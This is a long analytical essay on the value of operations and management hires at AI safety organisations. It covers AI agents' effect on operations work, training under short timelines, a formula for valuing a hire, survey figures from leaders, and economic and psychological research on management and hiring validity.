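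The tasks that AI agents can do most easily are probably not the ones the field lacks people for. 80,000 Hours finds that organisations can most easily hire outsiders when the steps of a job are clear and someone can check how well it was done. Those conditions also make a job easier to give to an agent. Jobs that require leadership, creativity and difficult judgements are the hardest to fill from outside, because those skills are hard to turn into a system. Agents may therefore reduce the demand for bookkeepers and schedulers long before they help an organisation that can't find a chief of staff.

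Reliability will also affect how much staff time agents save. If an agent handles 1,000 payments a month and gets 99 per cent of them right, it makes ten mistakes. If staff must check every payment to find them, the organisation may save little time. An agent that flags the 30 payments it is most likely to have got wrong, and is almost never wrong about the rest, saves nearly all the work. The person who designs these checks needs to understand the finances better than someone who only enters the payments.

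There are few public accounts of AI safety organisations using AI in this way, and most are about hiring, as with 80,000 Hours' headhunting service. GiveWell's advert for an "AI enablement" post suggests that at least one charity expects the change to create some operations work. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people who run fellowships are usually very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, though some would use it to reject obviously unsuitable applicants. Zurek hears that it hasn't worked very well, but this is anecdotal.

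AI has also given recruiters more applications to read. In the invented research group described earlier, reading 200 applications took 17 hours. If AI tools double the number of applications, reading them all would take 33 hours. An AI system that safely rejected half of them would only bring the recruiter back to 17 hours.

Staff numbers at 80,000 Hours are slight evidence that AI agents are not yet replacing operations staff there. The share of its staff who worked in operations was 29 per cent in summer 2025 and about 27 per cent in 2026, a smaller fall than replacement should have caused. However, the organisation was also preparing to double in size, which requires extra recruiting and planning, so agents may have kept the share from rising.

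AI agents could make the shortage of senior staff worse in the long run. Several of the leaders described earlier began with routine work, such as managing an office, and gradually took over parts of their manager's job. If an organisation gives this work to agents, it may stop hiring the juniors who would have become its chief operating officers. It could still train people by giving them small projects to run from the start, but a senior colleague would have to find time to supervise them.

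### Two years of training and short timelines

Some forecasters expect that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems will be able to replace the best human researchers. A person who begins a two-year course in January 2027 would finish at the start of 2029, possibly after those systems have arrived. Whether the course would still be worthwhile depends on how soon AI also takes over management, which may happen later than it does for research.

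Suppose this person thinks AI is equally likely to take over the job at the end of 2027, 2028, 2030 or 2035. They can either take the two-year course, or spend three months learning about AI safety and start work in April 2027.

| AI takes over the job at the end of | Years worked after three months' preparation | Years worked after two years' training |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2028 | 1.75 | 0 |
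| 2030 | 3.75 | 2 |
| 2035 | 8.75 | 7 |
| Average | 3.75 | 2.25 |

On these assumptions, the longer training has to make the person about two thirds more effective in every year of work (3.75 / 2.25 = 1.67). If they rule out the two earliest dates, the averages become 6.25 and 4.5 years, and the training has to make them only 39 per cent more effective. If they think the years just before very capable AI arrives will matter most, the case for starting early becomes stronger again.

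The comparison assumes that the person can get a job after three months, which is realistic mainly for people who have already managed teams. Short timelines therefore favour experienced managers and give employers a reason to accept them before they know the field well. Someone straight out of university may not have that option, and a job at a growing company is often better for them than a course because they are useful while they learn. 80,000 Hours recommends start-ups with 10 to 100 employees, since smaller ones often have no time to train people and larger ones divide the work too narrowly.

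Short timelines also make employers less willing to train people. An organisation that expects the next two years to be its most important will hesitate to spend three months teaching someone, and may prefer a contractor who can start immediately. But if it trains nobody and AI develops more slowly than it expects, it will face the same shortage in 2029, with two fewer years to solve it.

The skills would still be useful elsewhere if AI safety organisations stopped needing more staff because, for example, donations fell. Tanya Singh told 80,000 Hours that people can take operations skills from one cause to another as priorities change. Changing causes would help less if AI had reduced the need for staff, because agents that can run a research group's operations could probably do the same work for a hospital or a malaria charity.

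## How the impact of one hire is estimated

How much difference someone would make in a job depends on how much more the organisation would achieve with them than with whoever it would otherwise hire, and on what each of them would do if they didn't get the job. People in effective altruism often express this difference in money so that they can compare working for a charity with donating to it. 80,000 Hours has used a unit called the "donor dollar". A result is worth 100,000 donor dollars if a donor would have to spend about $100,000 to cause something equally good. The unit's value changes because an extra dollar does less good when donors have already given a lot, and people disagree hugely about how much good it does.

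### A formula for the value of a hire

A manager or operator mostly affects results through other people's work, so the simplest estimate starts with the team:

*V* = (*g* − *b*) × *N* × *v*

Here *g* is the share by which this person would raise the team's output, and *b* is the share by which the next-best candidate would raise it. *N* is the number of people on the team, and *v* is the value of an average member's annual output. The difference between *g* and *b* measures replaceability, meaning how well the organisation would have filled the post without this person.

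Suppose a research group of 20 people is hiring a chief operating officer, and each person's work is worth $300,000 a year. The group's yearly output is worth $6 million, so a candidate who raises it by 5 per cent adds $300,000. If the next-best candidate would have raised it by 3 per cent, or $180,000, choosing the better one adds $120,000 a year. Salary doesn't appear in this calculation because the group would pay either of them about the same.

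The value is higher if the group would have taken six months to find the next-best candidate. For those six months, the better candidate adds the full 5 per cent, worth $150,000. For the rest of the year, they add only the extra 2 per cent, worth $60,000, which brings the first-year total to $210,000. Salary matters in this case, because the group would have saved half a year's pay while the post was empty.

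A fuller estimate also counts any later hires that happen sooner because of the new person, the work that the next-best candidate does elsewhere, and whatever the new person gives up by taking the job. The table adds these to the same example.

| Part of the estimate | Assumption | First-year value |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the next-best candidate | 2% of $6 million | $120,000 |
| The post isn't empty for six months | 3% of $6 million for half a year | $90,000 |
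| Salary the group would have saved | Half of $150,000 | −$75,000 |
| Two researchers start three months sooner | Half a staff-year of work, minus $60,000 in pay | $90,000 |
| The next-best candidate works elsewhere | A slightly better result at another charity | $40,000 |
| The new person gives up another option | Donations from a job in business | −$50,000 |
| Total | | $215,000 |

The total is almost the same as the simpler figure of $210,000, but only because the additions and deductions happen to cancel. Anyone who wants a high estimate can easily leave out the deductions. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) lists two more deductions, for the time colleagues spend managing the new person and for any harm to the organisation's culture.

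Speeding up later hires could matter more than the table suggests. In its 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders how long they would wait to get two good hires instead of one now. The median answer was two years, which implies that a two-year delay halves the value of a hire, a loss of about 29 per cent a year. Three people answered six months. Some respondents may have thought they had no use for two people with the same skills, and 80,000 Hours warned readers not to make big changes to their plans based on the answers.

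### How much each assumption matters

The table below changes one assumption at a time in the basic estimate of $120,000 a year.

| Change | New yearly value |
|---|---|
| The next-best candidate adds 4% instead of 3% | $60,000 |
| The next-best candidate adds 6% | −$60,000 |
| This candidate adds 10% instead of 5% | $420,000 |
| The team has 5 people instead of 20 | $30,000 |
| A staff-year is worth $1 million | $400,000 |
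| A staff-year is worth nothing | $0 |
| A staff-year does $300,000 of harm | −$120,000 |

The estimate is so sensitive because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the true gain from each candidate could be two percentage points higher or lower than expected, the value could be anywhere from −$120,000 to $360,000. An employer may be fairly sure that a chief operating officer would help but have little idea whether the person it chose is better than the runner-up.

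The employer's choice can also matter a lot even when candidates differ only moderately. 80,000 Hours imagines three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, each using $100,000 of a manager's time. Once that time is subtracted, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. Hiring the best candidate rather than the runner-up adds $40,000 with or without the subtraction, although the subtraction makes the best candidate look five times as valuable instead of 36 per cent more valuable. The example mainly explains why an employer might leave a post empty after rejecting people who could do the job.

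Nobody has good figures for the gain itself. 80,000 Hours bases much of its case for this career on the claim that a great operator can multiply a whole team's output, but it doesn't estimate by how much. In its guide to organisation building, 80,000 Hours says people are on track if they can multiply a superior's time by more than 2 to 20, depending on the job, but it doesn't explain how to measure this. It might mean that a chief executive who spends an hour briefing a chief of staff hands over work that would have taken the executive between two and 20 hours. At ten to one, two hours of briefing a week would save the executive 18 hours. In a team of 20, that is just over 2 per cent of everyone's time, or nearly 7 per cent if an hour of the executive's time is worth three of anyone else's.

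*Cost-effectiveness of operations management* tried to measure the gain with a survey in late 2022. Its author asked more than 300 people how much good a dollar spent on operations managers did compared with a dollar spent on staff of all kinds, but received only 11 estimates. The combined average ratio was about 4.5, with a likely range from 1.3 to 13, but two of the estimates averaged 136 and about 1,360. The author had expected a ratio close to one, because an organisation that gets more from operations managers than from other staff should hire more of them until the advantage disappears. One commenter suggested that the jobs might be very valuable while the people in them were easy to replace, in which case *g* and *b* in the formula would both be large and nearly equal.

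### When the organisation's work does no good

An operator who doubles an organisation's output achieves nothing if its work is useless, and increases the harm if its work is harmful. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Scared Straight, a programme meant to deter children from crime that led them to commit more. Good recruiting and finance would have helped it reach more children. 80,000 Hours therefore tells people to choose a problem first, then an organisation with an effective solution, and only then a post. It also warns people who build their skills at a leading AI company to consider whether their work could increase the risks from AI.

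In AI safety, people disagree about whether the danger is real and whether particular projects reduce it. Joel Tan raised this problem with a measure 80,000 Hours had developed for the impact of career changes. Someone who doubts that advanced AI is coming might value the changes at nothing, and someone who thinks that drawing people into AI speeds up its development might give them a large negative value. Tan thought this made it hard for an outside funder to trust the estimates.

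The formula can include such doubts if *v* is an average weighted by probability. Suppose a candidate for the research group thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that each staff-year does $500,000 of good, a 30 per cent chance that it does nothing and a 10 per cent chance that it does $500,000 of harm. The average is $250,000, so the candidate would do $100,000 of good a year. If the chance of good is instead 30 per cent and the chance of harm 40 per cent, with the chance of no effect still 30 per cent, the average is −$50,000 and the candidate would do $20,000 of harm a year. A candidate could reasonably spend more time estimating these probabilities than working out whether they would raise output by 4 or 5 per cent.

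### What leaders say a hire is worth

Surveys have asked leaders to put a monetary value on a hire, rather than building an estimate from assumptions. In 2017, 80,000 Hours asked how much money an organisation would need to make up for a typical recent hire not having been available, to it or anyone else, for another three years. It repeated the question in 2018 with slightly different wording. Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of movement leaders asked how much money they would need to accept their second-choice candidate, and how much to leave the post empty.

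| Survey | What the money would make up for | Junior hire | Senior hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Three years without a recent hire | Median $250,000; mean $1.2 million | Median $1.0 million; mean $7.6 million |
| 2018 | Three years without a recent hire | Median $450,000; mean $1.05 million | Median $3.0 million; mean $7.4 million |
| 2024 | Hiring the second choice | Mean $88,737 | Mean $455,278 |
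| 2024 | Leaving the post empty | Mean $272,222 | Mean $1.45 million |

None of the surveys separates operations from other work. In 2018 the typical senior posts were director of operations, director of research and chief executive or founder, while the junior ones included research assistants, events organisers and web developers. 80,000 Hours therefore asked two managers specifically about operations staff. Kyle Scott of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, valued a good junior hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute said he would value excellent operations staff towards the high end of the survey's figures, with senior ones at several million dollars. He added that a typical project manager at the institute raised about $1 million a year in grants. 80,000 Hours called these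 figures "highly approximate", and the two managers were likely to give favourable answers because they had hired operations staff themselves.

The averages depend heavily on a few people. One outlier raised the 2017 mean for a senior hire from $3.6 million to $7.6 million, which implies an answer of about $100 million, given 24 respondents. When it published the 2018 results, 80,000 Hours gave the 2017 mean as $8.2 million without explaining the change. Medians are more reliable here, but even the senior median tripled in a year. 80,000 Hours still thought the two sets of answers were very similar. Nine of the 27 people who priced a senior hire in 2018 said $10 million or more, so the high figures aren't all due to one respondent.

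Leaders' answers to another question from 2017 can be used to roughly check these prices. The median answers were that doubling their funding for three years would let them do 28 per cent more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 40 per cent more. Suppose an organisation has 20 staff and spends $2 million a year. Doubling its funding would cost $6 million over three years and produce an extra 0.84 of a normal year's output (three years at 28 per cent). At that rate, one year's output is worth about $7.1 million.

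The 2017 senior median of $1.0 million over three years would then equal about 5 per cent of the organisation's yearly output, an average employee's share. The 2018 median would equal 14 per cent, which is believable for a research director or for an operator who makes everyone noticeably more productive. The 2018 mean would equal more than a third, which is hard to believe of a typical senior hire. The 2018 junior median would equal only 2 per cent. These shares would be higher if the first extra dollars did more good than the last, but they suggest that the medians are less extreme than they first appear.

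### Why the answers may be too high

The earlier questions said only that the person would be unavailable, so some leaders may have imagined the role staying empty for three years and others a slightly worse colleague filling it. 80,000 Hours says the 2017 figures already allow for the chance that the organisation would hire someone else, but Rethink Priorities says the earlier surveys did not adjust for this. Candidates who subtract the value of a replacement from a figure that already excludes it will underestimate their impact, and those who don't subtract it from a figure that includes it will overestimate their impact.

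Leaders were also estimating the value of people they already employed. An organisation that loses a trusted employee must search again, train someone and accept that the new person may fail. Hiring a new applicant involves the same work and risk. In *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, 80,000 Hours used this difference to explain why organisations that valued their staff so highly were hiring so few more. An organisation could value last year's hire at $1 million and still have better uses for its managers' time than another search.

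80,000 Hours suggested that an organisation producing $10 million of value a year might gain $1 million from one more employee, but gain even more if its managers worked on something else instead of hiring. In a discussion about the value of the next hire, one participant replied that the employee therefore contributes $1 million minus the value of that other work. If the managers could have produced $950,000 without hiring anyone, the new employee adds only $50,000, and might do more good by keeping a well-paid job and donating.

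80,000 Hours agreed that applicants should subtract the time spent hiring them from estimates of their impact, but thought that leaders had already allowed for the time spent managing them afterwards. If hiring a junior employee takes a month of a senior colleague's time, and that month is worth five of the junior's, the correction is 5 of the 36 months covered by the survey, or 14 per cent. The correction would be much larger for leaders who forgot about management time altogether, and nobody knows how many did.

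Respondents may also have placed little value on extra money. An organisation that can easily raise money has no urgent use for another $1 million, so it may ask for several million before giving up a colleague. In theory it could pass the money on to a charity that needs it more, but 80,000 Hours doubts that many respondents considered this. 80,000 Hours drafted a question that would be more useful to donors, in which a genie offers a leader either an unusually good applicant or a sum of money for any organisations the leader chooses.

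Employers have some incentive to give high figures, because these flatter their staff and their own work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this bias, but points out that a leader who says money matters less than people may discourage donors. Respondents may also have found it embarrassing to name a huge sum. 80,000 Hours thought that most people had answered after only a couple of minutes, and those who took part in 2018 may have remembered the previous year's results. It is also much easier to imagine losing a colleague than to think of everything the organisation could do with $3 million or how it would adapt after a few months.

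Peter Hurford, who had hired for several charities, had not experienced any of this. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* quotes him as saying that he felt more limited by money, management capacity and the danger of growing too quickly than by a lack of good applicants. He had already turned down senior candidates he would have loved to hire. For his organisations, the formula would give a small difference between the first choice and the second.

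Rethink Priorities' 2024 questions avoid several of these problems, and the answers to them are much lower. The new questions are about choosing between applicants rather than losing an employee for three years, so the drop doesn't show that leaders had become less impressed by their staff. The questions also don't specify a period, so one respondent may have valued a year's work and another a whole career at the organisation. Some respondents still found them too difficult.

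The 2024 answers are most useful for comparing candidates. On average, leaders would have needed about three times as much money to leave a senior post empty as to accept their second choice, so the second choice would provide roughly two thirds of the first choice's value. In the invented example above, the figure was 60 per cent, because the next-best candidate raised output by 3 per cent instead of 5. Rethink Priorities also noticed that the median value of a second-choice junior candidate, $95,000, was close to the cost of making a hire, so many organisations may be right to reject everyone except their favourite.

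### Why employers don't pay more

If a senior hire is worth $1 million a year, an employer who can't fill the post should be willing to pay far more than the usual salary. An employer who can't afford to is short of money as well as people, as a reader quoted in *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* pointed out.

80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2017 whether they would raise salaries and received mixed answers. Some worked at institutions that limited pay. Some thought higher salaries would attract few of the most suitable candidates, because those candidates were also the most altruistic. Others thought their organisation couldn't train and learn to trust more people any faster. The most common worry was fairness, since an organisation that offers a newcomer much more than existing staff must either raise everyone's pay or face resentful colleagues.

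One leader estimated that raising salaries by 50 per cent might change the decision of one candidate in ten, but would increase the organisation's total costs by about 30 per cent because it would want to raise all salaries. For an organisation that spends $2 million a year and usually hires four senior people, the increase would cost $600,000 a year and bring in an extra 0.4 of a hire. The extra 0.4 of a hire would be worth $400,000 at the 2017 median of $1.0 million per senior hire and $1.2 million at the 2018 median of $3.0 million, so the organisation should raise salaries only at the 2018 median.

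Low salaries are therefore consistent with the lower survey figures but hard to reconcile with the higher ones, at least for organisations with money to spare. They are also weak evidence of any one person's value, because a salary reflects what an employer must pay to attract someone, and a person who cares about the mission may accept much less than they are worth to it.

### An office manager in Oxford

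Trajan House is an office building in Oxford that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute and several other organisations. In 2022, while hiring a successor, its first office manager published an estimate of what a good office there was worth. The manager admitted to being biased, but the estimate is useful because, unlike the survey answers, it includes the steps used to reach it.

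At the beginning of the year, 50 people who used the building answered a survey that asked how many extra productive hours they got each week from working there. The average answer was 5.9. The manager multiplied this by the number of regular users, which was between 50 and 80, to get more than 400 hours a week. That total requires about 68 users. At $50 an hour, which the manager thought much too low, 400 hours a week is worth just over $1 million a year. The figure would be about $770,000 with 50 users and about $1.2 million with 80.

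In the formula, an extra 5.9 hours is nearly 15 per cent of a 40-hour week, *N* is about 68, and *v* is $104,000 a year. But this is the gain from the whole building, compared with wherever people would otherwise have worked. Some of it came from the desks, the food and the company of other researchers, and Oxford University employees ran the reception and maintained the building. People who found the office unhelpful had probably stopped coming and may not have answered the survey.

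The estimate also leaves out costs. *Shutting down the Lightcone Offices* reports that another shared office, which opened in 2021, cost $70,000 a month in rent alone, or $840,000 a year. If Trajan House had cost as much, most of the $1 million would have gone on the building.

The manager's own contribution depends on how much worse the office would have been with a different manager. This manager spent about 40 per cent of the week improving the office, for example by reducing noise in the cafeteria and trying out new caterers, and only about 20 per cent on requests for things like chargers. If these improvements gave each of 68 people half an hour more a week than an ordinary manager would have, they would be worth about $88,000 a year at $50 an hour. The true difference might be ten minutes or two hours, and the survey can't show which.

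Even $88,000 would be a lot for a job with modest pay. A 2026 advert on the *Opportunities Board* offered $55,000 to a manager for MATS's London office. An ordinary manager would be paid the same salary, so it isn't a cost of choosing the better one. A colleague who ran community programmes was sad when this manager took the job because he thought it was less useful than community work, but he changed his mind after working in the building for a while.

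### The candidate who goes elsewhere

When someone accepts a job, the person who would otherwise have got it is free to do something else. 80,000 Hours argues that this makes replaceable jobs better than they look, because the hiring organisation's estimate doesn't include what the other candidate does instead.

A commenter in an online discussion of hiring compared two candidates, one who would add $500,000 a year and another who would add $400,000. If the weaker candidate can't find another useful job, the net gain from the stronger one accepting is only $100,000. If the weaker one finds a job that is just as valuable, the net gain is close to $500,000. The commenter had once assumed something like the higher figure, but after seeing how many strong people couldn't get junior posts, they thought it more likely than not that the other candidate would be out of work for a long time, or would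 keep an ordinary job and donate far less. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the expected net gain would be $300,000.

The freed candidate may in turn displace someone. Suppose they take a post at another charity and add $400,000 there. If the charity would otherwise have hired someone who added $350,000, it gains only $50,000, and the total gain also includes whatever the displaced person adds elsewhere. If the charity would otherwise have found nobody, it gains the full $400,000. Freeing a candidate is therefore most useful when other organisations have posts they can't fill, as many say is the case for senior management, and least useful for junior jobs with a hundred good applicants.

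For the same months, a hire can't be credited with both filling an empty post and freeing someone who would otherwise have taken it. If the post would have stayed empty, accepting it didn't free anyone.

An applicant's estimate also has to include the chance of rejection. 80,000 Hours said in 2019 that the success rate at these organisations was usually below 10 per cent, and sometimes far below. For the chief operating officer's job in the example, a 5 per cent chance of adding $120,000 a year makes the application worth $6,000 for each year in the job. That easily justifies spending a day on a work test, but not giving up a good career to wait for such a job.

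### Everyone claims the same results

Suppose a research project worth $100,000 needs both a researcher and an operations manager, and would fail if either left. Each can truthfully say that the project's whole value depends on them. Adding the two claims gives $200,000, twice what the project is worth.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when donors, founders, managers and researchers each count everything that would not have happened without them. At the Future of Humanity Institute, for example, a project manager may have raised $1 million a year by writing the grant applications, but the institute also needed researchers whose ideas the funders wanted to support. Similarly, 80,000 Hours used GiveWell to illustrate how valuable staff could be. GiveWell then had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, or $4 million per employee, but donors supplied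 that money and charities used it.

Adding up separate claims of impact overstates the total less when each contribution is modest. If a good office raises a team's output by 15 per cent, a chief of staff by 10 per cent and a research manager by 20 per cent, together they raise it by about 52 per cent. The losses from removing each one separately add up to about 59 per cent of the original output, so the claims overlap only slightly.

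A person deciding whether to leave a project is right to count everything that depends on them, as long as the others will stay. But when several people each reason this way, the group can end up doing less good than it could. Suppose the researcher and the operations manager could each do $70,000 of good in another job, and their current project is worth $100,000 but would fail if either left. Both stay, because leaving alone would lose more than it gained. If they left together, they would do $140,000 of good, but they can only discover this by comparing their options as a pair.

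A funder who wants to divide the credit can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds across every possible order of joining. In this example, whoever joins last adds $100,000 and whoever joins first adds nothing, so each gets credit for $50,000. The shares always add up to the true total, which makes them suitable for reporting what a grant achieved, but they don't show what would happen if the operations manager resigned.

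### Comparative advantage

A person can be better at research than at operations and still do more good in operations. For example, Aisha and Tom might be choosing between a research post and an operations post at the same organisation, with nobody else available.

| | Value added in research | Value added in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Aisha | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| Tom | $200,000 | $50,000 |

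Aisha is better than Tom at both research and operations, and research is her stronger skill. If she does research and Tom does operations, they add $350,000 between them. If they swap, they add $450,000, because the swap loses $100,000 in research but gains $200,000 in operations. Economists would say that Aisha has a comparative advantage in operations.

The result depends on who else is available. If Tom would rather work for a software company than do either job, Aisha should do research, because whichever post she refuses will stay empty. If another researcher as good as Aisha applies, the case for her doing operations becomes even stronger. 80,000 Hours therefore tells people to compare themselves with others who might take these jobs rather than with the general public. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had a doctorate and Snyder-Beattie was working on one when they chose to focus on operations,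 because they thought they had a greater advantage over their colleagues there.

People may find it hard to judge how much difference they would make. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told 80,000 Hours that almost everyone he knew who was good at operations failed to see why others thought it was special. Caitlin Elizondo of the Centre for Effective Altruism had made the same mistake. She suspected this was because teachers constantly compare pupils' academic work but hardly ever their ability to organise things. Someone who finds operations easy may assume that the next candidate would too, and so underestimate their own impact. They could ask a hiring manager who has seen both kinds of applicant how they compare with each.

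## What research on management and hiring shows

Nobody seems to have measured how much a chief operating officer or research manager adds to the output of an AI safety group. But economists have measured the effects of better management in factories, in routine service work and at a large technology company, and psychologists have studied how well employers can predict job performance. Their results suggest realistic values for *g* and *b*, which in the formula for the value of a hire are the shares by which two candidates would raise a team's output.

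### Better management in Indian textile plants

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, offered free consulting to large Indian textile firms. The consultants examined all the plants but helped only a randomly chosen group to carry out the recommendations. Productivity in that group rose by 17 per cent in the first year.

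According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial, quality defects fell by about a third and stocks by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4 per cent. Productivity probably rose more than output because the plants tied up less money in stock and spent less time repairing faults. A research group has no stock to reduce, so the rise in output may be the better comparison. The changes raised annual profits by about $325,000 per plant. The consulting cost $75,000 per treatment plant at a reduced rate, and would have cost about $250,000 commercially.

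Plants that received only the diagnosis usually didn't adopt the harder practices, such as daily quality meetings or clearly defined responsibilities. This suggests that a group with poor systems needs someone to stay and set up better ones, because a consultant's report alone may change little.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still much better managed than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. Two of the most common explanations for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. An AI safety group that hires a COO for a two-year "impact sabbatical" could similarly lose some of the benefit when the COO leaves.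 The shortage of directors' time also resembles Penrose's limit on growth.

These plants had obvious problems to fix. A research group that already has clear roles, accurate accounts and weekly meetings would gain less from the same kind of help.

### When a worker gets a different boss

A group deciding between two managers needs to know how much managers differ. In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2014) studied four years of records from a large, unnamed services company. Its computers timed 23,878 workers, who each handled about ten customer transactions an hour in teams of about nine. Workers had about four bosses on average, so the economists could compare each person's speed under different bosses. New workers filled whatever places were vacant, and several statistical tests showed little sign that the company assigned the best workers to the best bosses.

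A boss who was better than 90 per cent of the others got about six more transactions an hour (6.5 per cent) out of a team than a typical boss did, and about 12 more (13 per cent) than a boss who was worse than 90 per cent of the others. The larger gain is slightly more than a team of nine would get from adding a tenth worker.

Lazear and colleagues also estimated that a team with an average boss handled about 18 more transactions an hour than it would with no boss, which makes a boss worth 1.75 workers. This estimate is much weaker, because no team in the data worked without a boss. It depends on the assumption that a boss near the bottom of the range is worth as much as a worker near the top.

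The benefit of a good boss mostly disappeared after a worker moved to another team. About 35 per cent of the difference between bosses remained after six months and 26 per cent after a year. A group therefore can't have one excellent manager train everybody and expect the improvement to last.

Bosses also had less effect on each person in larger teams. A boss's total effect grew in proportion to *N*^0.7, where *N* is the number of workers, because some of the boss's time helped everyone at once and some helped only one person. If the same held for a team of 20, the gain per person from a very good boss would fall to about 5 per cent over a typical boss and 10 per cent over a poor one. This applies better to research managers than to COOs, since a good payroll system helps 20 people almost as easily as nine.

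These bosses mainly taught and motivated people. They rarely hired people or assigned tasks, which are a large part of management in a research group, so the study may understate how much research managers differ. It may also overstate it, because a worker who handles transactions too slowly can improve the same afternoon, whereas a researcher with a weak idea may need months to find a better one.

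The company that Lazear and colleagues studied didn't give its better bosses larger teams, even though it had daily output figures for every worker. They suggest that it may have struggled to tell which bosses were better. The leaders of an AI safety group have no such figures, so their impressions of how much a particular manager has raised output deserve considerable caution.

### Managers and staff turnover

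Engineers and marketing staff at a technology company are a closer comparison for AI safety staff. In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, Hoffman and Tadelis (2018) studied tens of thousands of skilled employees at one. Employees were asked to rate their manager on six points, including whether the manager set clear expectations, coached them and deserved their trust, and about 95 per cent answered.

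Managers at the 90th percentile of ratings lost about 60 per cent fewer staff than managers at the 10th percentile. About 0.8 per cent of staff left each month under the better managers, compared with 2 per cent under the worse ones. In a group of 20, about 1.8 people would leave in a year instead of 4.3.

If each post stays empty for three months and the new person is half as productive as usual for the next three, each departure loses the group four and a half months of work. Avoiding 2.5 departures would therefore save about 11 months of work, or nearly 5 per cent of the group's yearly output. Compared with a typical manager, the better one would save about half as much.

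The 60 per cent figure comes from a method that corrects for noise in the ratings, and the uncorrected effect is about a third as large. Hoffman and Tadelis also looked separately at people who had just joined the company or changed manager. The effect was in the same direction, but these groups were small enough that the differences in total departures could be due to chance. The evidence was stronger for voluntary departures of people the company wanted to keep.

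People with better-rated managers didn't consistently get better performance reviews, larger pay rises or more promotions. This is a reason to doubt that a good manager will make every researcher noticeably better. But the managers could have improved output in ways these measures missed. An engineer might write much better code without getting a higher rating, for example, and Hoffman and Tadelis point out that productivity in some of these jobs is hard even to define.

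The effect on departures was also slow to appear. It was fairly small in a new manager's first six months, and most of it came in months seven to twelve. An organisation that expects the next year to be its most important would get little of this benefit from a manager it hires today.

### Research laboratories and paperwork

There is little evidence from research groups. One thesis, *Does management matter in scientific laboratories?*, reports a survey of the heads of medical research laboratories at Harvard Medical School. The work of better-managed laboratories received more citations, and the link was stronger for younger laboratories. That fits the idea that new groups have the most to gain from management. But good research may also lead to good management, if successful scientists find it easier to attract organised colleagues and the money to pay them.

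Harvard Business School's *Managing Scientific Research* describes a related project that interviewed the heads of more than 130 laboratories, and states that little is known about how management affects medical research. Another team surveyed 570 postdoctoral researchers about their laboratory heads to develop a questionnaire, described in *Leadership, management, and team practices in research labs*, that measures how well a head builds relationships and directs research. Researchers could use the questionnaire to test whether better heads produce better science, but that was not the survey's purpose.

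No experiment seems to have compared research groups that received an operations manager with similar groups that did not. If researchers spend 85 per cent of their working time on research, and an operations team takes over enough paperwork to raise this to 95 per cent, the share 80,000 Hours reports for MIRI, they gain about 12 per cent more research time. Removing every remaining form and errand would add only another 5 per cent. An hour of paperwork may take away more than an hour's worth of research if it interrupts work on a difficult problem, or less if the researcher does it when too tired to think.

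### Choosing among hundreds of applicants

A group can gain from a better manager only if it can recognise one. Psychologists measure how well a selection method works by its *validity*, the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance, usually as judged by a supervisor. A validity of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean the method was no better than choosing applicants at random.

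Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that most hiring methods predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. The table compares their estimates with a widely cited summary from 1998. The last column converts the 2022 figures into the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen applicants would do the job better.

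| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same planned questions and the interviewers score the answers the same way. An unstructured interview is more like an ordinary conversation.

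The estimates fell mainly because an earlier statistical correction had been too large. An employer that hires only people with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed, which makes the test look less useful than it is. Earlier researchers raised their estimates to correct for this. But *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that about 80 per cent of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer hadn't chosen with that test, so those studies needed little or no correction.

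Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking "flawed and misleading". They object that it corrects the figures for some methods and not for others, so part of the difference between two methods may come from the correction. They also object to comparing interviews, a way of collecting information, with mental ability, a quality that an interview might measure. The small gap between structured interviews and job knowledge tests is therefore a weak reason to prefer one to the other. The advantage of structured interviews over unstructured ones is better supported, since it appears in both the 1998 and 2022 estimates.

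Validity also varies between employers. In about one workplace in ten, structured interviews have a validity below 0.18, which is less than the average for unstructured ones. Work samples vary less, with an equivalent figure of 0.21. Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of five common methods, including structured interviews and mental ability tests, and found an average validity of 0.47.

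Suppose an employer could interview all 200 of its applicants. With structured interviews, the top scorer's expected performance would be better than that of about 88 per cent of applicants. With unstructured interviews, the figure would be about 70 per cent. Doubling the applicants to 400 would raise the 88 per cent only to 89. An employer with plenty of applicants would therefore gain far more from better interviews than from more advertising.

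Employers can't interview 200 people, so they reject most applicants at the first stage, often with only a CV to go on. Years of experience are almost useless for choosing between applicants, although the studies don't show whether this is also true of experience in helping an organisation grow from 30 people to 100. A short exercise based on the job, marked the same way for everyone, would probably be a better first filter. However, most of this research predates language models, which applicants can now use for exercises they do at home, so employers might need to watch them do a second exercise live.

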